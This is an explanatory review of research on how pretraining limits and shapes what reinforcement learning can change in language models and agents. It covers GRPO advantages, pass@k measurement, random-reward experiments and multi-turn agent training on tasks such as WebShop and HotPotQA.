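# How pretraining limits and shapes what reinforcement learning can change in language-model agents

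## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and interactive tasks

A language model is a neural network that, given the text so far, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. A language-model agent is a language model connected to something it can act on, such as a web shop, a code terminal or a puzzle game. The model writes a command, and a program carries it out and returns the result as text. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model generates these attempts itself, and it starts with habits learned from text during an earlier stage called pretraining. Researchers disagree about how much those habits limit what reinforcement learning can change.

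### Where the habits come from

The habits begin in pretraining. A developer takes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that each token becomes as probable as possible given the tokens before it:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe pretraining as behaviour cloning, because the network learns to continue a text as its writer did. The objective includes no task or goal, but the model still ends up with a probability for every action an agent could take, because an action is itself a short text. The probability that a model types "search[red shoes]" on the front page of a shop is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each given the page and the tokens before it. The output layer gives every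 token a positive probability, so no action has a probability of exactly zero, though many are too unlikely to ever appear in practice. A model's pretraining prior is the set of probabilities it gives to actions and other texts because of pretraining, before any reward. The model can also be seen as a policy, which is a rule that maps the history so far to a probability for each next action.

Developers rarely go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on selected data, such as mathematics or code. Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model by imitation, using demonstrations that pair a prompt with a response written by a person or another model. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, because the model writes its own responses and a program or a second model scores them.

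*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes taking a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model through all of these stages, though it doesn't use the word mid-training. The starting point was a code model that solved 12.5% of MATH, a set of competition problems. Continued pretraining on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by fine-tuning on worked solutions, raised this to 46.8%. Reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions then raised it to 51.7%. The first figure was measured with different prompting from the later two, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gain came before reinforcement learning. The term "base model" is used inconsistently in this literature, and its useful sense is the model just before the reinforcement learning under study. For DeepSeekMath, that is the fine-tuned model, not the original code model.

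### A shopping trip as a decision process

Researchers describe an interactive task as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has five main parts. The *state* is the true condition of the environment, and the *observation* is the part of it that the agent sees. An *action* is anything the agent may do in that state. The *transition* rule determines the next state, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result.

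*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the definition with a simulated store of 1.18 million real products. The state is the current page, which can be a search, results, item or item-detail page. The agent can type a query on the search page and can only click buttons on the others. The transitions are deterministic. The observation is the page's text and the shopper's instruction. The store computes the reward using each product's list of attributes, which the agent cannot see.

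A trajectory is the full record, in order, of the actions and observations in an episode. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced a widely used format for mixing written reasoning with actions, includes an episode that starts with a request for a three-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin at under 50 dollars. The agent first searches for "3 ounce bright citrus deodorant sensitive skin", and the store returns the first page of 50 results. A matching deodorant at $10.99 is listed first, followed by a ginger one and a cedar-and-patchouli two-pack. On the second turn the agent clicks the top result, which opens an item page with five scents and three sizes. It selects bright citrus on the third turn and the single three-ounce bottle on the fourth, and each time the store only confirms the click. On the fifth turn it buys the deodorant, which ends the episode.

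The agent receives a reward only when it buys a product. The reward is the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the product satisfies, multiplied by a factor that drops when the product is of the wrong type. If the request counts as one attribute (sensitive skin), two options (scent and size) and a price limit, the agent receives 4/4 = 1 for the five turns above. An agent that buys without clicking the two options receives 2/4 = 0.5, and no page before the purchase shows that its reward will be lower.

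A single maths question is a degenerate case of the same formalism, as Zhang and colleagues set out. The prompt is the only state, the complete answer is the only action, and the episode then ends. Whatever the model needs must already be in the prompt or in its parameters. In the shop, the agent cannot know the stock until it searches, and a poor first query limits what it can click on the second turn. It can also run out of turns. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, allowed 10 turns per attempt when training on WebShop and 30 in a household simulator. This cap is the interaction budget, written $T$. Good trajectories are also rarer in longer tasks. If an agent has an even chance of choosing the right action at each of ten turns, it gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

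A good attempt often differs from a bad one in a recurring way of acting, or behaviour pattern, more than in any single click. Yao and colleagues show two attempts at buying white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. A person searched, opened an item, went back, rewrote the query as "66 x 66 blackout shades", picked the size and colour of a different product and bought it, earning a reward of 1.0 in eight actions. Their trained agent searched once, opened an item and bought it, earning a reward of 0.2. Searching again after a disappointing result is a pattern that would help in many tasks, but the agent did not use it here.

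### How reward changes a policy

The simplest way to train on reward is the policy gradient. In the notation of Xi and colleagues, with $\tau$ for a trajectory and $R(\tau)$ for its reward,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The training program samples a trajectory from the current policy, finds the parameter change that would make each action in it more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. Here $s_t$ is the history that the model has in view. Because one number scores the entire trajectory, pointless clicks in a successful attempt become more likely along with the useful ones, and it takes many samples to tell them apart. The expectation is over trajectories that the policy itself produces, so the reward never directly changes the probability of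 an action that the model doesn't sample. That probability can still change indirectly, because all actions share the same parameters and training on one affects similar ones, but nothing directs the change toward higher reward.

Raw rewards make for a noisy gradient, so practitioners subtract a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected anyway. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of comparable size to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem and uses their average instead. The *advantage* of attempt $i$, the number that multiplies its gradient, is

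$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j .$$

If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125, so the successful attempt gets +0.875 and each failed one gets −0.125. The original GRPO also divides these values by the group's standard deviation, which changes them to about +2.65 and −0.38 and so gives more weight to a lone success on a hard problem. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

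Now let all eight fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. If all eight succeed, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0 again. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general case for win-or-lose rewards. With $k$ wins in the group, the GRPO update is exactly

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions that would make the winning and the losing attempts more likely. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. It peaks when wins and losses balance and vanishes when $k$ is 0 or $G$. A unanimous group therefore teaches nothing about the task, though a penalty for straying from the starting model, where training includes one, may still act on the parameters.

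Unanimous groups are common. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 maths problems for which Llama-3.1-8B had a recorded success rate over 64 attempts. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would still give none with groups of 64. The training recipe in *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that at a fixed group size it discards the hard problems, so training shifts towards problems of medium difficulty.

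Partial credit reduces the problem. In WebShop, one purchase can score 0.2 and another 0.5, so a group of attempts with no perfect purchase can still provide a training signal. Many environments don't give partial credit, including three of the five that Xi and colleagues used, where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else.

### What an ideal learner would do with a rare behaviour

How far could reward raise a behaviour that the base model almost never shows? There is an exact answer for an idealised learner. Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model at the start of training. The learner maximises

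$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best possible policy under this objective:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

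The form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

If a winning behaviour earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of the winning behaviour by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A behaviour with prior probability 0.001 rises to 22.03/(22.03 + 0.999), or about 96%. One that starts at 0.000001 reaches only about 2%, and one that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the reward.

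The 2% depends heavily on $\beta$ and is not a ceiling. At 0.04, the coefficient that *DeepSeekMath* used, the same reward of 1 multiplies the odds by about 72 billion and raises the one-in-a-million behaviour's probability above 99.99%. The iterative form of GRPO in that report also replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each round, so a second ideal round at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the probability from 2% to 99.8%. In theory, training can make any behaviour likely unless its starting probability is exactly zero.

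The formula describes a learner with access to the reward of every possible behaviour, but real training has rewards only for the attempts it has sampled. If each attempt wins with probability 0.001, a group of eight contains at least one win with probability $1 - 0.999^8$, about 0.8%, or one group in 125. Groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, raise that only to 6%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the average number of attempts needed to collect at least one win and one loss, $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which is shown in the last column below.

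| Prior probability of the winning behaviour | Ideal optimum at β = 0.1 | Chance of a win in a group of 8 | Average attempts until both a win and a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 57% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 96% | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 2% | 0.0008% | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | never |

A large training run can use a thousand attempts to teach one lesson, but rarely a million. Learning speeds up after a few early wins. Once they have raised a behaviour's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, nearly 8% of groups contain a win. Learning therefore depends heavily on whether the first wins ever appear, which is why some experiments count successful groups, those in which at least one attempt uses the behaviour in question and wins.

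### Measuring what a model can reach

An average success rate cannot show whether training has made a model more reliable at something it could already do or taught it something new. Researchers usually distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts solves a problem. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large $k$ comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all. For example, a base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1000 of 63%.

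Running $k$ attempts once and looking for a win gives a very noisy estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplies the standard remedy, which is to draw $n \geq k$ attempts, count the $c$ that succeed, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-sized selections that contain no success. If a model makes ten attempts and two succeed, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, about 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into $1-(1-p)^3$ instead gives 0.49, and this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. Pass@k rises quickly with k when successes are not rare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 50 successes in 200 attempts, where pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is above 0.94. A two-dimensional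 version for agents, PASS@(k,T), varies both the number of attempts and the interaction budget.

### The question in dispute

Reinforcement learning results on WebShop seem to conflict. In 2022 Yao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to BERT, a pretrained text encoder, and the agent did worse than a fixed rule that pastes the instruction into the search bar and buys the first result. When they first trained the agent to imitate about a thousand human shopping trips, its success rate reached 29.1%. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation raised the average score from 59.9 to 62.4 and cut the average trip from 9.4 pages to 4.8, but the success rate fell slightly to 28.7%. Four years later Xi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, on WebShop with no shopping demonstrations beforehand, and its average score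 rose from 28.6 to 86.5.

One explanation is that the newer model already made good purchases often enough before reinforcement learning for rewards to make them more common. On this view, reinforcement learning mainly changes how often existing behaviours occur and adds no new ones. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of agent training, expect the opposite, that a model exploring by reward can discover strategies absent from human-curated data. Interactive tasks give that idea some support, because each of the model's actions depends on observations that it did not write and could not have predicted.

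A third view emphasizes the model's starting point. Xi and colleagues observed their untrained model pasting entire instructions into the search bar and then losing track of the constraints among the results. If general-purpose models bring such habits to interactive tasks, mid-training or demonstrations may have to change them before reward has useful behavior to reinforce. The three positions disagree about whether reinforcement learning in an environment can make a model do things that its base model would not have done in any realistic number of attempts and, where it cannot, whether other training beforehand can.

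## The view that reinforcement learning mainly reweights what pretraining taught

Researchers who hold the reweighting view point to the huge number of things a language model could write. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, contrast language models with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch and kept finding new strategies. A language model chooses from far more possible actions than a Go player, and almost all token sequences are nonsense, so an untrained network would practically never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by making sensible attempts likely. But nearly every attempt available for reward then comes from the pretraining prior, and an attempt that strays far from the prior usually makes no sense and scores zero. Yue and colleagues therefore call the prior a double-edged sword. If they are right,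 reinforcement learning should make a model succeed more often and write with less variety, without adding much to the set of problems it can solve.

In most experiments on this question, the model answers mathematics problems in one turn and a program checks the final answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Convergence on one format

Developers seldom publish their pretraining data, so outsiders usually can't check whether the data already contained a behaviour that appears after reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) made this possible to check by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical datasets. Three of the datasets pair questions with solutions in recognisable formats. TinyGSM has short programs that open by restating the question, OpenMathInstruct1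 has code in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has ordinary prose. The researchers then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tracked the format of every answer.

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the questions. Its accuracy rose fastest during the switch. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 attempts also rose by about five points, but pass@64 fell towards the end of training, which suggests that the model had lost some of its less common ways of reaching a correct answer. When Zhao and colleagues made the KL penalty ten times stronger, the model still wrote some solutions in prose and reached a similar pass@1, and its pass@64 no longer fell.

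Models did not always converge on the format they used most at the start. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, yet it converged on TinyGSM. In most runs the small models converged on the format that was most accurate after pretraining, as the reweighting view would predict. But a model pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 converged on that format and finished with lower accuracy, even though it started with a similar mix of formats and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a failure of reinforcement learning. Scale also mattered, since a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same three datasets converged on prose, which was its rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. Neither a format's starting frequency nor its starting accuracy is therefore enough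 to predict whether a model will converge on it.

Switching formats also can't explain all of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a small model on TinyGSM alone, so it had no other format to switch to, and reinforcement learning still raised its accuracy. A larger model with TinyGSM as its only question-and-answer data went from 4.8% to 9.6% on MATH-500, a harder test, although all the rewarded questions came from GSM8K. Training could have reweighted smaller habits within the format, such as how carefully the model sets up a calculation. But if such changes count as reweighting, the view is hard to refute, because every change in a language model's output is a change in the probabilities of tokens it could already produce. The view is testable only as a claim about which problems a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts.

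### Reliability and reach

Yue and colleagues used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reinforcement-learning versions scored higher with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its reinforcement-learning version at 128 attempts.

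The two measures diverged in one of their training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection. All scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
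| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled, but pass@256 fell by about three points. The decline takes time to appear. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, compared with 69.1 for the base model.

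The trained models mostly solved problems that the base models also solved. With repeated attempts, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In one batch of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, 19 of which its starting model had also solved. Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was about the same as on the more likely of its own answers. This sample is small, but the result is consistent with the others.

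A base model that makes hundreds of attempts may guess a correct number. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the GSM8K questions that each model rarely got right. The base model had found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such questions. The results followed the same pattern on programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by distillation, meaning it learned to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every number of attempts, so the models trained on reward were not held back by a lack of capacity in the network.

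*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models question by question, because an average score can stay the same when a model gains some questions and loses as many others. It counts a question as part of a model's empirical support if at least one of a fixed number of attempts passes the checker. One comparison covers 3,404 questions, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. The base model and its trained version both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. The trained model solved 48 that the base model did not, but failed 175 that the base model solved. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight models studied, although the margins were sometimes small. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that might change if the experiment were run again.

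These losses can occur alongside large improvements in reliability. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, training raised the share of questions solved on the first attempt from 4% to 28%. But with 1,024 attempts per question, the base model solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

Such losses don't follow from reweighting alone. Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal learner from the previous section, applied to one question at a time, multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is never below one, so pass@k cannot fall for any $k$. Real training differs because it uses only a sample of attempts and because all questions share the same parameters. Suppose one method solves nine problems in ten and another solves only the tenth. Rewarding the first method on the nine can make it more likely on the tenth as well, where it fails. This would produce the losses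 that both groups of researchers observed, but as a side effect of how training works, not a consequence of the pretraining prior.

Wu and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same mathematics dataset by reinforcement learning with DAPO and, separately, by supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower with 256 attempts (55.2% against 66.9%). The base model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts, so supervised fine-tuning had increased the share of problems the model could solve in that many attempts, while reinforcement learning had reduced it.

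### Choosing a better method

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an explanation for how accuracy can rise so much without new abilities. In their account, a model first selects a reasoning pattern, such as checking each step or checking only at the end, and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning mainly changes the selection. Suppose a model uses one pattern 90% of the time and gets 40% of those answers right, and uses another 10% of the time and gets 80% right. Its overall accuracy is 44%. If it switches entirely to the second pattern, its accuracy rises to 80%, even though it is no better at carrying out either pattern than before.

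Chen and colleagues tested this on several tasks. In the countdown task, the model adds and subtracts numbers from a list to reach a target, for example making 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7. They used another language model to sort the answers into patterns. To measure each pattern's success rate, they gave each model the opening of an answer that followed the pattern and let it finish. After PPO, the model had mostly stopped using one of the less successful countdown patterns and used the most successful one instead, while each pattern's success rate had barely changed. In a second task, the model evaluated a long arithmetic expression, and a pattern was the number of lines it used. The model again converged on the most successful pattern.

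If each pattern keeps a fixed success rate, the ideal learner from the previous section chooses among patterns by the same formula, with each pattern's success rate in place of the reward. If the KL penalty is weak enough, the learner ends up using mostly the most successful pattern, even if that pattern was rare at first.

Reaching that point can take a long time. In the simplest version of the model, the gradient changes a pattern's score in proportion to its current probability times the gap between its success rate and the average accuracy. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that at first uses the best pattern 5% of the time, the second-best 70% and a poor one 25%. If these patterns succeed 90%, 70% and 10% of the time, average accuracy is 56%. The update is then 0.05 × 0.34 = 0.017 for the best pattern and 0.70 × 0.14 = 0.098 for the second-best, almost six times as large.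 The best pattern therefore falls further behind at first, and training becomes fast only once average accuracy exceeds 70%. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on this delay that grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer relative to the others. They recommend fine-tuning on good demonstrations before reward training, because that can make the best pattern common.

The weakest part of the account is its assumption that success rates stay constant. Chen and colleagues report only that they "sometimes" stayed nearly the same. Zhao and colleagues also found that their TinyGSM-only model improved, which suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model better at a method it already uses, although the improvement could still be explained as reweighting if the method were divided into finer patterns.

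*Sparse but Critical* (2026) looks for the same kind of selection at the level of single tokens. It compares the next-token probabilities of a base model with those of its trained version and finds large differences at only a small fraction of positions. To test whether those positions matter, the researchers use cross-sampling, in which they insert some of the trained model's token choices as the base model writes a solution, or some of the base model's choices as the trained model writes. If the benefit of training lies in a few decisions, a few substitutions should improve the base model's solutions or worsen the trained model's. The paper concludes that the changes are sparse but critical.

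Sparse changes fit the reweighting view, but they don't establish it. If a solution depends on ten decisive tokens, and the base model would choose each one 10% of the time, it would make all ten choices about once in ten billion attempts. Training could make that solution routine by changing the model's choices at only those ten positions, which would in practice give the model a new ability.

### Gains from random rewards

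If reward mostly brings out what a model already knows, even a reward that carries no information might help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trainers rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models, from other developers, improved little or got worse under random rewards.

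Researchers disagree about why training on random rewards can improve Qwen's results on mathematics. Random rewards raise and lower the probability of each kind of answer equally often, so their effects should cancel out on average. However, PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, so they stop raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set ratio, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach it, because its limit would be 108%. Clipping may therefore favour tokens that were already likely, and in Qwen's case these may lead to a code-like style of reasoning that works well on mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Other researchers covered by the review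 argue that the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model.

Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards makes the model retrieve memorised answers instead of working them out. This would explain why the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release.

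Qwen and Llama differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a better-controlled experiment with two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. The researchers trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average, though its results also varied more, so the effect of random rewards must depend partly on what the model learned beforehand. It also depends on the prompts. In a small artificial setting, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that random rewards on a broad range of prompts severely damage a model's abilities.

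These experiments are good evidence that the starting model shapes the result of reward training, but weaker evidence about what an accurate reward can teach, especially where the model may have memorised the test.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning also tends to leave a model's other abilities intact, which is what one would expect if it makes small adjustments to existing behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this using two versions of the KL divergence between a target distribution $P$ and the model $\pi$. Supervised fine-tuning in effect minimises

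$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[\log P(y) - \log \pi(y)],$$

an average over the target's texts. If the model gives a demonstration a tiny probability, the cost is large, so training has to move the model towards that demonstration however unfamiliar it is. Reinforcement learning corresponds to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, P)$, an average over texts that the model itself writes. A good solution that the model never writes adds almost nothing to this average. The model can therefore reach a low cost by favouring the good answers it already gives, which protects its earlier abilities but also gives it little reason to find unfamiliar solutions.

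Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal learner also stays as close to the base model, in KL divergence, as its success rate allows. In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) use a similar idea of least change to explain why reinforcement learning on fresh samples causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) examines which part of reinforcement learning protects a model's old abilities. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, preserved them as well as GRPO did, so the protection did not depend on GRPO's way of calculating advantages. Supervised fine-tuning on answers written by the starting model caused severe forgetting, but forgetting fell when the researchers collected new answers from the current model at the start of every pass through the data. The benefit thus comes mainly from keeping the samples up to date as the model changes, which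 supervised training can also do.

### What repeated sampling can show

No finite number of failures proves that a behaviour is absent from a model. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 independent attempts at a question all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.037% at the 95% confidence level. With 256 attempts, the limit is about 1.2%. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 44% chance of failing 8,192 times in a row. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the questions that reinforcement learning seems to have taught it to solve.

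Allowing many attempts can also make the base model look more capable than it is in practice. In one graph-colouring task studied by Wu and colleagues, the base model solved none of the puzzles on the first attempt and 90% within 4,096 attempts, while the trained model solved 88% on the first attempt and all of them within eight. With enough attempts the two models might look equal, but only the trained model would be useful to someone who needs an answer. Comparisons at very large $k$ can show that the base model could reach a solution without showing that ordinary training would have found it.

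These studies tested many models but a narrow range of tasks. Yue and colleagues included programming and image questions, and Wu and colleagues added logic puzzles and factual questions, but in all of these the model wrote one complete answer without receiving new information along the way. Yue and colleagues suggest that interaction over several turns might produce experience that the prior does not supply, and experiments on multi-turn agents have since tested this.

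The form of the reward also matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours that the base model had almost no chance of producing. In the earlier example of ten decisive tokens, a model rewarded only for the final answer would first have to get all ten right by chance, which happens in about one attempt in ten billion. Rewarding each correct token could raise their probabilities one at a time, starting from successes that occur in one attempt out of ten. Few real problems come with such detailed rewards, and the experiments used an artificial sequence-generation task, but they show that the limit does not apply to all reinforcement learning.

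### Extending reach with a few demonstrations

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept much of the reweighting view's diagnosis and try to remove the cause, which is that problems just beyond a model's reach produce only failed groups and so give GRPO no signal. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which ones the model solves easily, rarely or never.
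2. Fine-tune the model on solutions to a few of the hardest problems, written by a teacher model.
3. Run GRPO on problems near the edge of the model's current reach, chosen so that enough groups still contain a success.

Each model saw between 60 and 103 teacher solutions in total over three rounds. The researchers applied the method to five models and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and MATH-500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Summed across the five models, the base versions failed to solve 538 problems within 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable after training. The total fell only to 350 because the trained models failed on 38 problems that their base models had solved.

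The teacher's solutions gave the model text it had not written, so these gains don't show that reward alone expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model expands that range. Cai and colleagues did not test a model that received only the teacher's solutions, so their results can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the curriculum. The results do suggest that a model may need very few demonstrations before reward becomes useful on problems it could not solve.

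Their results for ordinary reinforcement learning challenge the reweighting view more directly. Without any teacher, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum's 33.3%. The gain is only about seven of the test's 30 problems, but the model also improved on the 2024 AIME and MATH-500. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, pass@256 on MATH-500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. The average loss of half a point therefore combines large gains for some models with large losses for others.

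## The view that interaction lets reinforcement learning extend what a model can do

An agent receives new text from its environment at every turn and can use it to choose its next action, whereas a model that answers a mathematics question in one turn receives no such feedback. On the extension view, an agent that practises using this feedback during reinforcement learning may learn to complete tasks that its base model would fail in any realistic number of attempts. The main evidence comes from experiments in which trained agents solved more problems than their base models even when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for most single-turn tasks.

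### What an extra turn provides

Suppose a user asks for the nationality of a film's director. An agent with a search tool can look up the film, read the director's name and then search for that name. An agent limited to one search per attempt cannot do this, even over many attempts, because each attempt starts without the name found in the previous one.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, use this example to argue that pass@k is not enough to measure what an agent can do. Their alternative, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem $q$ succeeds when each attempt may use at most $T$ turns:

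$$\text{PASS@}(k,T) = \Pr\big[\text{at least one of } \tau_1,\dots,\tau_k \text{ succeeds}\big], \qquad \tau_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q;\,T).$$

As with pass@k, the estimate is computed from $n$ attempts, of which $c_T$ succeed, but each value of $T$ has its own set of attempts. At $T = 0$ the agent must answer from memory, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k. Raising $T$ lets the agent gather more information within each attempt, rather than giving it more attempts of the same kind as raising $k$ does.

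The value of that information depends on how hard it is to guess. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove this for an extreme case, in which a solution requires the output of a function that behaves randomly and returns $m$ binary digits. The same model is $2^m$ times less likely to write the solution when it has to guess the digits than when it can call the function, or about a million times less likely for 20 digits. A nationality is much easier to guess, so an agent that never learns the director's name could still correctly answer "French" in a few of its 64 attempts.

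The proof concerns only access to a tool, but the accompanying experiment combines tool access with training. Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, and compared it with the untrained model working in text alone. Each model had 256 attempts at each of 512 hard problems. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the trained model and 1.8% only by the text-only model. Some or all of this gain may come from the interpreter. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require giving both models the same tool and the same number of turns.

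### Training an agent to search

Zhai and colleagues met this condition in an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took their search questions from HotPotQA, whose crowdsourced questions are meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first, name both subjects, so the agent can look them up in either order. Bridge questions, like the one about the film director, require the agent to read about the first subject to identify the second. For each question, the agent searched ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and each search returned the paragraph that best matched the query's words.

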